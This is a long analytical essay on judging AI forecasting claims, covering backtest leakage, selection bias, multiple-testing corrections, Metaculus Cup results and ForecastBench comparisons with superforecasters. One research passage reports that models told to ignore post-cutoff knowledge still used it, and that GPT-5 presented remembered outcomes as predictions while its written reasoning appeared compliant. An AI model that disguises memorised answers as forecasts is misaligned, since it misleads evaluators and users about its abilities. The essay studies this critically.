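Questions that researchers write afterwards, from news reports, can also be so specific that nobody would have thought to ask them in advance. One question in Dai and colleagues' dataset is whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues judge that more than 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, although they call the estimate subjective. Even weak text classifiers got more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in them.

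News reports also leave gaps because journalists stop writing about a company after it closes. A question about the company's revenue two quarters later is therefore unlikely to enter the dataset, though a forecaster might well have faced it at the time. Metrick avoided the same problem with investment newsletters by including those that had closed.

### Can a model ignore what it knows?

Questions whose answers a model can't have seen are scarce, so some researchers use older ones and tell the model to ignore everything after a chosen date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. 201 of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and 276 after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the models had followed this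 instruction and the two groups of questions were equally hard, the models should have scored about the same on both.

The models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only a third for politics, perhaps because the models' training data contains so much about elections and wars.

Checking the models' written reasoning didn't reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length kept to the date limit in 98.8% of their explanations, slightly more often than the other models, but their gap between old and new questions was larger (0.097 against 0.067).

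Leakage probably accounts for only part of the 52% figure. Newer questions may be harder, and models can legitimately do better on periods their training data covers well. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by enough to fail the usual check for leakage.

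Li and colleagues best answer this objection with questions about late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored better on them than GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September (0.136 against 0.204). On questions too recent for both models, DeepSeek scored slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21), so it wasn't simply the better forecaster. But its training data also contained more background about late 2024, so its advantage doesn't prove that it had memorised the answers. The instruction to stop at January 2023 failed either way, because DeepSeek should have used neither the answers nor the background.

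In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), two economists at the Bank of Russia, test a model by changing the date in the prompt instead of comparing old questions with new ones. They give the model some economic statistics from, say, spring 2005, tell it that today is 15 May 2005, forbid it to use any knowledge from after May 2002, and ask for the Federal Reserve's interest rate a year ahead. A second prompt contains the same statistics and prohibition but gives today's date as one long after the model's release. A model that obeyed the prohibition should give the same range of forecasts both times.

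All the tested models failed this test. They also failed a second version, which allows knowledge up to the supposed forecast date and checks whether remembered background, such as the policy debates of the time, changes the forecasts. These failures show that a model's memory influences its forecasts. However, the tests don't measure how much accuracy memory adds, and passing them wouldn't prove that a backtest is free of leaked information.

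When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if on a past date, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy stayed almost the same. The instruction mostly made GPT-5 present remembered answers as predictions.

Researchers can estimate leakage better by looking for a sudden worsening in a model's scores at its cutoff, because memorised answers stop at that date while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually around it. Zhang and Stadie use this test and also compare the model with a second one that can't have seen the outcomes. Among frontier models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. Five other models had looked suspicious in a simple before-and-after comparison, but the researchers found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested. The tests could have missed small leaks, but the results are a reason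 not to assume that every good backtest is contaminated.

### The 2024 claim of a superhuman forecaster

In September 2024, Phan, Khoja and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety released a report, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. The announcement, *AI forecasting bots incoming*, introduced their GPT-4o-based system, FiveThirtyNine, and claimed that it beat experienced human forecasters and roughly matched crowds of them. It called the system superhuman in the sense that a crowd is, since crowds usually outperform individuals.

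The evidence was a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine, before recalibration | 0.0999 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.0952 |
| FiveThirtyNine, after recalibration | 0.0934 |

The system lost to the crowd until its makers recalibrated its forecasts with Platt scaling, which they didn't do to the crowd's forecasts. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch reasonably asks whether the system would still have won if both had been recalibrated.

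The winning margin of 0.0018 is also so small that a single leaked answer could account for it. Over 177 questions, the margin adds up to about 0.32. A forecast of 0.4 for an event that happened scores 0.36, but with the answer leaked, the score would be close to zero. Luck could explain the margin just as easily. If the system and the crowd typically differed by ten percentage points, the standard error of the comparison would be about 0.005, more than twice the margin.

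Phan and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by discarding articles that obviously contained later information. Paleka and colleagues point out that such a filter misses some leaks and can introduce bias. For example, an article may have pointed to the wrong outcome before someone corrected it. A forecaster without later information would have read the original and been misled, but the filter removes the article.

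The makers also assumed that GPT-4o had no information from after October 2023. Danny Halawi, the lead author of the earlier backtest, disputed this because the model had information about Mike Johnson becoming Speaker of the House of Representatives at the end of that month. The Metaculus dataset included a question about this event.

Halawi then ran the system's own code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. It scored 0.195 against the crowd's 0.141. The new questions were evidently harder, since the crowd did worse too, but the system went from roughly matching the crowd to trailing it by 0.054. Recalibration had improved its earlier score by only 0.0065, so it's unlikely to have closed that gap. Halawi published the result informally, and it doesn't prove that leakage caused the original success, because the two sets of questions may have differed in other ways. But leakage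 would produce this kind of decline relative to the crowd.

FutureSearch discloses a commercial interest in the dispute. It sells AI forecasting, and a simple system that beat crowds would make much of its work obsolete. It also withdrew one criticism after readers pointed out that it had misread how Phan and colleagues calculated their scores, but its main objections don't depend on that mistake.

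It found a similar problem in a 2024 paper by Hsieh and colleagues, who compared prices on the prediction site Manifold from 15 April with AI forecasts made on an unspecified later date. They relied on Google's date filter to keep out newer information, but El Lahib and colleagues' results suggest that the filter doesn't do this reliably.

### Stored pages

Saving web pages in advance is a more reliable way to block later ones. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* describes sending software agents to collect 10,000 to 20,000 pages about each question while its outcome is still unknown. Later models can search that collection but not the internet. The first set had about 150 questions, and a second has 1,500 questions and about 15 million pages.

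Nobody can edit the stored pages, but El Lahib and colleagues note that the system ranked them using a live Google search, so some hindsight could remain. Stored pages also don't stop a model from recalling outcomes in its training data, so the questions are no longer a fair test for newer models whose data covers those outcomes. FutureSearch says that usable questions generally go back only a few months. Over such a short period, a small error in a model's training cutoff matters, and the company's article gives the cutoff of Claude 4.5 Sonnet as both June and July 2025.

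In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built a larger archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Searches return only those written before the chosen forecast date. The archive can't limit what a model learned in training, so the researchers used nine openly available models that were older than the questions. Each model forecast 216 Polymarket questions as of the day before the market closed. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B improved the most, and its score fell from 0.234 to 0.179.

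The choice of questions reintroduced hindsight. The researchers had a language model look up each market's outcome in the archive and kept only markets for which earlier posts strongly supported what happened. This would tend to exclude markets where Reddit users had been confidently wrong. The selection makes searching Reddit look more useful than it would have been at the time, and it would also give any model that used Reddit an unfair advantage in a comparison with the market price. Hindcast's archive is a good tool, but a fair test would choose questions by how much people had discussed them, without looking at who turned out to be right.

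Another approach is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, has proposed training one on data up to 2019 and asking it to predict events such as Covid-19. Such a model could not have memorised the answers, but the existing ones are small. Qian and colleagues tested three families of them and found that their accuracy was close to guessing both before and after the cutoff, so the results are little guide to how a leading model would have forecast.

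### Filters and the BLF result

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, combined several defences in a backtest of a system called BLF. After each search, BLF updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence. Four safeguards limit what it can find:

- The search engine returns only pages dated before the forecast.
- A second language model removes pages whose text mentions later events.
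- Tools that fetch data, such as share prices, stop at the forecast date.
- A block list covers web addresses that might show the outcome.

Murphy used questions from two ForecastBench rounds in October and November 2025 and, to avoid memorised answers, chose models whose stated cutoffs were earlier than the questions.

Another model checked 2,272 search results from the October round. It classified 341 as leaks, of which the filter had caught 320. Leaks made up 1.5% of the results that BLF received, similar to the 1.65% that Alur and colleagues reported for their backtest. But a single page can reveal an answer, so the share of questions affected matters more. BLF received at least one leak on 14 of the 76 questions for which it searched the web, or 18%.

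A model made these judgements, and some are wrong. For example, it flagged one page about Ethiopia only because of the title of a linked article. The filter also removed 577 results that the auditor considered clean, so BLF may have had less legitimate information than it would in real use. Cutting off a data series at the right date doesn't guarantee that its numbers are the ones people saw at the time, because official statistics are often revised later.

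The results use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better:

| Questions | What BLF had to beat | Baseline's score | BLF's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from markets and forecasting sites | The crowd forecast or market price | 81.5 | 2.3 (not significant) |
| 200 from databases | A historical frequency | 58.3 | 4.5 (significant) |
| Both, weighted equally | Both baselines | 69.9 | 3.4 (significant) |

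BLF's statistically significant overall lead over a baseline that includes the crowd depends on the database questions, such as whether a share price will rise. No crowd forecast those questions, and the baseline was how often similar questions had resolved Yes. Even with the crowd's forecast in its prompt, BLF's lead on the other questions was small and not statistically significant. All of that lead came from the November round, but the published search audit covers October.

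In Brier scores, that lead is about 0.026 against 0.034. The difference adds up to 1.6 over 200 questions, and about five leaked surprises could produce that. The backtest is therefore decent evidence that BLF beats historical frequencies, but weak evidence that it beats crowds. Murphy also states that the test doesn't establish how well BLF would do live.

It is still unclear how closely any of these methods reproduces a live result. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers still need to check directly whether replaying stored pages gives the same results as live forecasting.

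### What live tests cost

A live test closes every route for leakage at once, so researchers don't have to trust a cutoff date or a filter.

A live test can still mislead if its organizers publish scores early. Suppose it includes many questions about whether something will happen before 2040. The ones that have resolved by 2027 will mostly be Yes, because most of the Nos can't resolve until 2040, so a forecaster who gives high probabilities to everything will look good for years. The solution is to group questions by deadline and score each group only after its deadline has passed.

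The main drawback of a live test is the wait. Murphy can backtest BLF five times on all 400 questions in one to three hours, for about $250. Some of those questions are about outcomes 90 days ahead, so a live version would take at least three months. With a backtest, a developer can compare ten versions of a system in a couple of days. In a live test, the ten versions could run side by side, but the developer would need another three months to test any improvement based on the results.

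Live tests finish sooner when the events are frequent. During the 2026 football World Cup, researchers asked six leading models for forecasts before each of the 104 matches, and after 39 days they had 4,494 scored predictions. Many of those predictions concerned the same matches, so they provide much less independent evidence than predictions about 4,494 separate events would, and they were all about football. Tests on slower subjects have to wait for the outcomes. A live test of whether today's models can forecast five years ahead will finish in December 2031, by which time their developers will probably have replaced them many times.

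## How much of the record is missing, and how many others tried?

A swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a certain share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week the swindler writes only to the 512 people who got the correct prediction, and splits them the same way. After ten weeks and 2,046 letters, one person has seen ten correct predictions in a row and may pay for an eleventh.

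The recipient of the ten correct letters might calculate that a guesser gets ten yes-or-no calls right only once in 1,024 attempts. The calculation is correct, but the scheme was certain to produce one such record. To judge the record, the recipient would have to know how many letters the swindler sent and which predictions the others contained. An AI forecasting system's record needs the same check, even if every forecast in it was live and no answer could have leaked.

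### Four ways to get a flattering record

A company can make a forecasting system look better than it is, without meaning to deceive anyone, by testing ten versions and publishing only the best result. In the 177-question backtest behind the 2024 claim of a superhuman forecaster, the difference between the system's score and the crowd's had a standard error of roughly 0.005. If ten equally good versions had independent errors of that size, the best would look about 0.008 better than it really was, which is four times the margin by which the system beat the crowd. Versions of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller, and there is no evidence that the system's makers chose their result this way. But readers can't rule it out without knowing how many versions they tried.

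Trading stories have the same gap. The founders who told Astral Codex Ten that their bots made huge profits may all have been truthful, but founders whose bots lost money had less reason to say so.

Failures also disappear from the record when those who failed drop out. Fund companies close or merge their worst funds, so a list of today's funds omits them. In *Returns from Investing in Equity Mutual Funds 1971 to 1991*, Malkiel (1995) found that surviving American share funds returned about 17.1% a year between 1982 and 1991, while all funds, including those that had disappeared, returned about 15.7%.

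Dropouts can even make luck look like lasting skill. Brown, Goetzmann, Ibbotson and Ross (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, simulated fund managers who had no skill but took different amounts of risk, and removed the worst performers each year. Among the remaining managers, those who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second half too. This happened because managers who take big risks tend to rank near the top or the bottom, so the risk takers who survived the removals were mostly those who had been lucky throughout. Bots that make extreme forecasts can look skilled for the same reason when the worst performers drop out.

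Surveys of bot makers also underrepresent unsuccessful bots, because Metaculus requires prize winners to reply but not other entrants. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, 29 winners and 10 non-winners replied in fall 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 34% of the winners had their bots look up similar resolved questions, compared with none of the non-winners. The figure for non-winners is based on only those ten volunteers.

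A forecaster can also improve their record by choosing which questions to answer. Picking easy ones is enough to improve a Brier score. Peer scores remove most of that advantage, because the other entrants also do well on easy questions, but a forecaster can still skip subjects the others probably know more about.

Readers can be misled even when no records are missing. If 1,024 people each publish ten guesses about whether a share will rise or fall, there is a 63% chance that at least one person gets all ten right. A newspaper that then interviews the winner has chosen its forecaster after seeing the results.

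### How good does the luckiest entrant look?

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports 274 entries in Metaculus' summer 2026 bot tournament. If all 274 bots had been equally skilled, with independent errors, their average scores would still have differed by luck, and the highest would be expected to finish about 2.85 standard errors above the mean. Someone who tested only that bot would calculate that luck produces a score that good about once in 460 attempts.

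The expected advantage of the luckiest entrant depends on the size of the field:

| Equally skilled entrants | Expected best score, in standard errors above average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 54 | 2.28 |
| 274 | 2.85 |
| 1,130 | 3.28 |

Luck raises the best score more when a field grows from one bot to ten than when it grows from ten to 274. A company that runs ten versions without disclosing it therefore gains a lot, but even in a huge field luck doesn't explain every strong result. Many bots also use the same few language models and make similar errors, so 274 bots have fewer than 274 independent chances at a lucky score.

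In its spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. The average scores of the top ten had standard errors of about 2.3 points. If all the bots were equally skilled, the luckiest would be expected to finish about 6 points above average. The winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9, and the tenth-place bot averaged 13.9. Luck alone can't explain those scores, so the leading bots were better than the typical entry.

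Their order is less certain. GreeneiBot2 finished ahead of Preseen-Atlas by 0.6 points a question, far less than the standard error of either score. Even its 5-point lead over the tenth bot is only about 1.7 standard errors if the two bots' errors were independent. Because all the bots answered largely the same questions, their errors probably overlap, which would make the lead somewhat stronger evidence than that.

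### Correcting for many tests

Researchers usually express the strength of a result as a p-value, the probability of a result at least that good if the system were no better than its baseline. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. If 274 bots were all only as good as the baseline, about 14 would pass this test by luck. *The copier line* compares 527 ForecastBench entries with a market price, and about 26 would pass even if every entry were only as good as the price.

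The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 274 bots, each would need a p-value below about 0.00018, which means a score roughly 3.6 standard errors above the baseline. This keeps the chance of even one false success below 5%, but it often misses real skill. A bot whose true advantage is 2.5 standard errors would pass an ordinary one-sided test about 80% of the time and the corrected one about 14%.

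A less strict method accepts that some successes will be false but limits their share. The expected share of false successes among all the declared ones is called the false discovery rate. Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the standard way to control it in 1995. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and gives the *k*-th smallest of *m* tests a limit of

(*k* ÷ *m*) × 0.05

The researcher then finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit, and counts that result and all those above it as successes. Here is an invented example with ten systems, five of which have p-values above 0.05 and are left out of the table:

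| System | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| D | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| E | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Without correction for multiple testing, five systems beat the baseline. Four still do after Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and only one does after Bonferroni. The looser Benjamini–Hochberg method suits a hedge fund choosing a few systems for further testing. The stricter Bonferroni method is more appropriate for a headline that one named system beats the market, because that claim has no support if the one result is a false positive.

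Both methods require a count of all the tests, including those that found nothing. Some of Metaculus' advice to bot makers shows why. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists several habits that were associated with better results in the fall 2025 survey, including capping extreme forecasts (p = 0.005), calling a language model more often (0.022), calculating historical frequencies (0.032) and looking up similar questions (0.04). If the survey compared twenty or more habits and all the others had p-values above 0.05, none of these four findings would survive either correction. The advice may still be good, and the review rates this evidence as only moderate.

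No correction is needed when someone names a single system in advance and tests only that one on new questions. Metaculus applies this idea by ranking bots on questions its Pro forecasters don't answer, then using that ranking to pick the bot team that faces the Pros.

### The Metaculus Cups

AI companies' best-known placings come from the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete on the same questions. The Cup takes place three times a year, with about fifty questions each time. According to *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, it is known for especially difficult questions and tends to attract more serious forecasters.

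In summer 2025 a system from the London start-up Mantic came eighth. The best bot in the previous Cup had come 25th. Participants had predicted that the top bot would score 40% of the top humans' average, but Mantic scored over 80%, according to a press report quoted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). Later Cups went better still for the bots:

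| Cup | Entrants | Answered more than 75% of questions | Highest AI placing | Metaculus' own simple bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 551 | 51 | Mantic, 8th | 37th |
| Fall 2025 | 539 | 42 | Mantic, 4th | 23rd |
| Spring 2026 | 1,130 | 54 | Preseen, 3rd | 33rd |

Mantic finished fourth out of 539 entrants in the fall 2025 Cup, but its real competition was about 40 forecasters, which puts it in roughly the top tenth. The Cup ranks people by total points, and most entrants answer only some of the questions. In all three Cups, everyone who finished ahead of Metaculus' simple bot had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Fourth is still a very good result, since those 40 or so are people who keep forecasting for months.

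Preseen's bot then dropped to about 40th in an interim table for the summer 2026 Cup, as Astral Codex Ten reported in July. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning that Cup at 15%, but another bot, laertes, was first on 20 August with 661 points, according to a table published by de Neufville. Two more bots, cassi and manticAI, were fourth and fifth with 557 and 533, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

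In September The Economist reported that AI now beats some of the best human forecasters. Alexander's claim about top humans rests partly on that article, but beating some of the best forecasters is a weaker claim than matching the best. The August table supports the weaker claim more clearly.

Much of such a table could be luck. In the spring bot tournament, a leading bot's score varied by about 38 points from one question to the next. If Cup scores vary as much, a total over fifty questions has a standard error of about 270 points, more than twice the gap between first and fifth place in August. By the same estimate, the luckiest of 54 equally skilled regulars would finish about 600 points above their average, close to laertes's score.

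The estimate may be too high because Cup scores count forecasts over the whole time a question is open, which could make the scores vary less. If they vary only half as much as estimated, luck alone wouldn't explain the leader's score, but it could still easily reorder the top five. *AI forecasting in 2026* also notes that top bots have finished both above and below top forecasters in recent Cups, and says this could be noise from small samples and many comparisons.

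Astral Codex Ten concludes from the spring result that humans and AIs are realistically in a "statistical dead heat". Like "parity", this may only mean the contest was too noisy to show a difference between them.

A reader also needs to know how many bots entered and how many each company ran. Published accounts of the Cups concentrate on the bots that did well, but the bot tournaments are easier to check. Of the 173 bots in spring 2026, Metaculus ran 62 and outside developers ran 111. Preseen had at least two entries, Preseen-Atlas in second place and Preseen-Chestnut in fifth. Two finishes near the top of a long tournament suggest that Preseen's success wasn't just one lucky result among several entries.

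Multiple entries could matter much more in a fifty-question Cup. Under the larger estimate of luck, if a company entered five equally good bots with independent errors, the best should finish about 310 points above their average. Bots from one company usually share models and research tools, so the gain would be smaller, but it could still raise the company's best finish by several places.

### When a system keeps placing well

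Luck in one Cup doesn't carry over to the next, so repeated high finishes are much better evidence of skill than a single one. Mantic has the best run of any AI system. It came eighth in summer 2025 and fourth that fall, finished in the top ten in spring 2026, and was fifth in the August table.

The summer 2025 result brought Mantic to public attention, so a fair test uses only the three later Cups. An average regular, competing with about 50 others each time, would reach the top ten in all three about once in 110 attempts. If nobody had singled out Mantic until August 2026, the calculation would have to include all four Cups and the roughly 50 regulars who might have had the same run. The chance that at least one of them would place in the top ten all four times by luck is about 8%. Mantic's run is therefore fairly strong evidence that its systems are better than the average regular.

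It is weaker evidence that they beat the best humans. The forecaster Ben Shindel was also in the top ten in spring and ahead of Mantic in August. Developers also change their systems as new models come out, so a year of good results may be better evidence about the company than about any single version of its system.

According to Astral Codex Ten, two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were also in the interim summer top ten. If places were decided purely by luck among the same 54 regulars, about two of the ten would repeat on average, and four or more would repeat about 7% of the time. This suggests that skill matters in the Cup, but also that most of a top ten can change within a few months.

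Preseen's drop from third in spring to about 40th is consistent with that. Neither Cup result is enough evidence to conclude that its bot was one of the three best forecasters in the Cup or that it was never any good. Its second and fifth places in the bot tournament are better evidence of its skill, because that tournament had about six times as many questions as a Cup.

### Registration, disclosure and coverage

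The usual remedy for selective reporting is to register forecasts in advance, with a timestamp that nobody can alter. This stops a forecaster from changing or inventing predictions after the event. But the swindler could have registered all 2,046 letters and still shown each person only the correct ones. Similarly, a developer could privately timestamp the forecasts of ten bots and later publish only the best set. Registration guards against this only if the register shows every set of forecasts the developer made.

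The developer also has to register which questions count, when the test ends, what the system has to beat and how to score it. *AI World Cup 2026* (2026) had ten AI assistants each make a single forecast of the whole football tournament before it began, so none could revise its answers. Even so, the ranking depended heavily on how the benchmark scored the knockout stage. Researchers who choose between reasonable scoring rules after seeing the results can therefore change which system wins.

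Disclosing every entry solves most of the remaining problem, and a public tournament does much of this automatically because weak bots stay in the table. The table still leaves out versions that a developer tested privately and never entered, and it may not show who owns each bot. An organiser could ask developers to declare all their entries and name one in advance as the main one. The others could still compete, but the developer couldn't wait for the results before deciding which bot represented it.

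Requiring entrants to answer every question would stop them from picking favourable ones, but bots crash and developers join late, so many organisers and researchers set a minimum instead. Hatch says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that his company, Good Judgment, requires at least 100 questions before considering someone for certification as a superforecaster. He also wants AI systems and superforecasters to compete on the same questions, with the same start time, access to information and scoring rules. These conditions are sensible, though Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services.

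Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* uses a similar minimum. Its analysis of the spring survey includes only the 42 bots with at least 100 scored questions, so that a few lucky forecasts can't distort the results. But a minimum can reintroduce survivorship bias. If developers switch off bots that start badly, those bots never reach 100 questions, and the remaining bots look better than the original field. To address this, the organiser can report how many bots fell short and their scores when they stopped.

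Ranking by total score instead of average score gives entrants a reason to keep answering questions. In the spring bot tournament, the bots futuresearch and winstonBot answered 51 and 137 questions. Metaculus notes that their average scores would have put both in the top five, but by total score they came 41st and 21st respectively. An average over only 51 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so futuresearch may have been excellent or just lucky.

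Total scores can also be unfair to a good system that misses questions. Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut both averaged about 18.3 points per question, but Atlas finished second and Chestnut fifth because Atlas answered 290 questions and Chestnut 228. The maker of another bot, nostreambot, estimated that it lost about 150 points by missing ten questions. Reliability matters to someone who needs a forecast every day, but the average is more relevant for judging how well a system forecasts when it works, provided that it is reported with the number of questions and a margin of error.

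Using total peer scores doesn't completely remove the incentive to choose questions either. A missed question adds zero to the total, the same as an average forecast, so a bot still gains by skipping a question on which it expects to do worse than the others. An organiser could remove that incentive by entering a poor default forecast for each missed question, but this would penalise technical failures even more heavily.

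The next test of the Cup results is the Fall 2026 Cup, which Metaculus is running from 28 August to 1 January 2027 with $5,000 in prizes. Anyone who thinks laertes led the August table through skill can predict now that it will make the top ten again if it competes. An average regular would do that about one time in five, so a single success would be only mild evidence of skill. A second success next spring would make the evidence much stronger.

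## Have AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench?

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had likely matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Each round of this live benchmark has about ten times as many questions as a Metaculus Cup, and an AI system has to answer at least 95% of them to be ranked. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, on different questions from those today's leading systems answered.

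The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but had published no result from it by early December. On 19 November, Alexander, who had recently talked to people at the Institute, still cited the July announcement. The claim of parity therefore rests on a statistical comparison of forecasts made as much as two years apart.

### How a round works

Every two weeks ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are market questions, taken from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One from September 2025 asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates by filling in templates with information from public data series. In the same round, one asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later, and another whether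 riots in the Philippines would become more frequent. A dataset question can have up to eight deadlines, from a week to ten years away, and forecasters give a probability for each.

The software picks the questions ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people when the Institute wants human forecasts. AI developers get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, which is too little time to answer hundreds of them by hand. Forecasters also see the latest value of each data series. For market questions, they see a market price that is ten days old when the forecasts are due.

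According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, results start to come in after 14 days, but a system joins the main leaderboard only after 50 days because early rankings are unstable. A separate preliminary leaderboard ranks newer systems on dataset questions alone, once at least 225 of those have resolved.

The overall score is the average of a forecaster's market score and dataset score, regardless of how many questions each is based on. *The copier line* counts 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset results for the superforecasters, so the 57 market questions determine half of their overall score. The dataset results include the same question several times if several of its deadlines have passed.

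### Adjusting for difficulty

When Murphy compared systems on ForecastBench questions, differences in difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores. The Institute therefore adjusts everyone's results:

adjusted Brier score = Brier score − difficulty of the questions answered + average difficulty of all questions

For market questions, difficulty is the Brier score of the market's price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose Ana scores 0.05 on questions where the market scored 0.04, and Ben scores 0.14 on questions where the market scored 0.16. Ana's raw score is much better, but she did slightly worse than the market, while Ben beat it. If the average difficulty of all questions is 0.08, Ana's adjusted score is 0.09 and Ben's is 0.06.

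This method assumes that prices were as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, the comparison understates the newer AI systems' skill, and if they have become less accurate, it overstates it. The method also assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, although *The copier line* shows that the typical forecaster does best against the market when the price is near 50%. But correcting for the mix of questions the superforecasters got would change their adjusted score by only about 0.0006.

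For dataset questions, which have no market price, a statistical model estimates the difficulty of every question and the accuracy of every forecaster together, using the overlaps in which questions forecasters answered. Two forecasters who share no questions can still be compared through others who answered some of the same questions as each of them, but errors have more chances to build up as this chain gets longer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 results, for example, GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, and the Institute acknowledged that the comparison was entirely extrapolated through intermediate models.

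The adjustment is still much better than using raw Brier scores. In the Institute's simulations, rankings based on adjusted scores correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings based on raw scores.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown these results on the Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Ana's 0.09 becomes 70 and Ben's 0.06 becomes 75.5. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that an index of 70 is the score of someone who gives 70% to everything that happens and 30% to everything that doesn't. That person would be on the right side of 50% every time, so Ana's 70 doesn't mean that she was right 70% of the time.

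Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was a proper score, then corrected this after readers objected. On a single question, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would get the best expected index by answering 100%. This incentive to exaggerate almost disappears with ten independent questions, so it hardly matters on a benchmark with hundreds.

### From a clear human lead to "likely parity"

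The human lead was clear at first and then narrowed:

| Results published | Superforecasters' Brier score | Best AI's Brier score | Same questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Yes |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) | No, adjusted |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 (Cassi and Grok 4.20, tied) | No, adjusted |

The 2024 result, from Karger and colleagues, is the only one in the table for which people and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time. The superforecasters' lead was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), and the best AI did about as well as the median of 500 members of the public, which scored 0.121.

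AI then improved faster than most people expected. In March 2026 Kučinskas and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected parity for May 2027, with a 95% range from April 2026 to May 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey published a month earlier, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028. The median expert expected this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

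On 6 July the superforecasters still ranked first overall with an index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026). Lightning Rod, which develops AI forecasting systems, placed fourth with 67.7. Ten days later the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of these was from the company Cassi. It searches for information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

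The Institute tested each system against the assumption that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. It estimated the effect of luck with a bootstrap, which recalculates the scores on thousands of random samples of the actual questions. Cassi's one-sided p-value was 0.41, so an equally accurate system would finish at least as far behind as Cassi did about 41% of the time by chance. The p-values were 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from Elon Musk's xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

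The results differed by question type. AI had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July, 17 entries were above them on the preliminary leaderboard. Early leads there can disappear. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on that board in March, but only one was by mid-April. However, the Institute's analysis suggests that the early rankings are robust, and a lead held by 17 entries is harder to dismiss than one held by four.

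Cassi ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time the Institute had seen an AI system do so. An anonymous entry also ranked above them. The Institute considers this significant because market questions often need judgement about unusual events, while dataset questions suit a machine that can look up many numbers. How well market questions test that judgement is disputed, and both the superforecasters and the AI systems could see a market price before answering.

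In its announcement, the Institute warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024, that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time, and that results could shift as more questions resolved. It also said that the evidence was more consistent with AI systems matching superforecasters than with AI systems beating them.

### "Indistinguishable" doesn't mean equal

The Institute's test may have had too little data to find a real difference. Google DeepMind's system had a p-value of 0.14, which means it finished about 1.1 standard errors behind the superforecasters. The 95% range for its true position runs from about 0.9 standard errors ahead of them to 3 behind, so the system may be slightly better than the superforecasters or clearly worse.

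The uncertainty is easiest to see on market questions. *The copier line* gives 95% ranges for both sides in August 2026, which convert to index points as follows:

| | Market index | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 | 73.3 to 80.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 72.6 to 79.6 |

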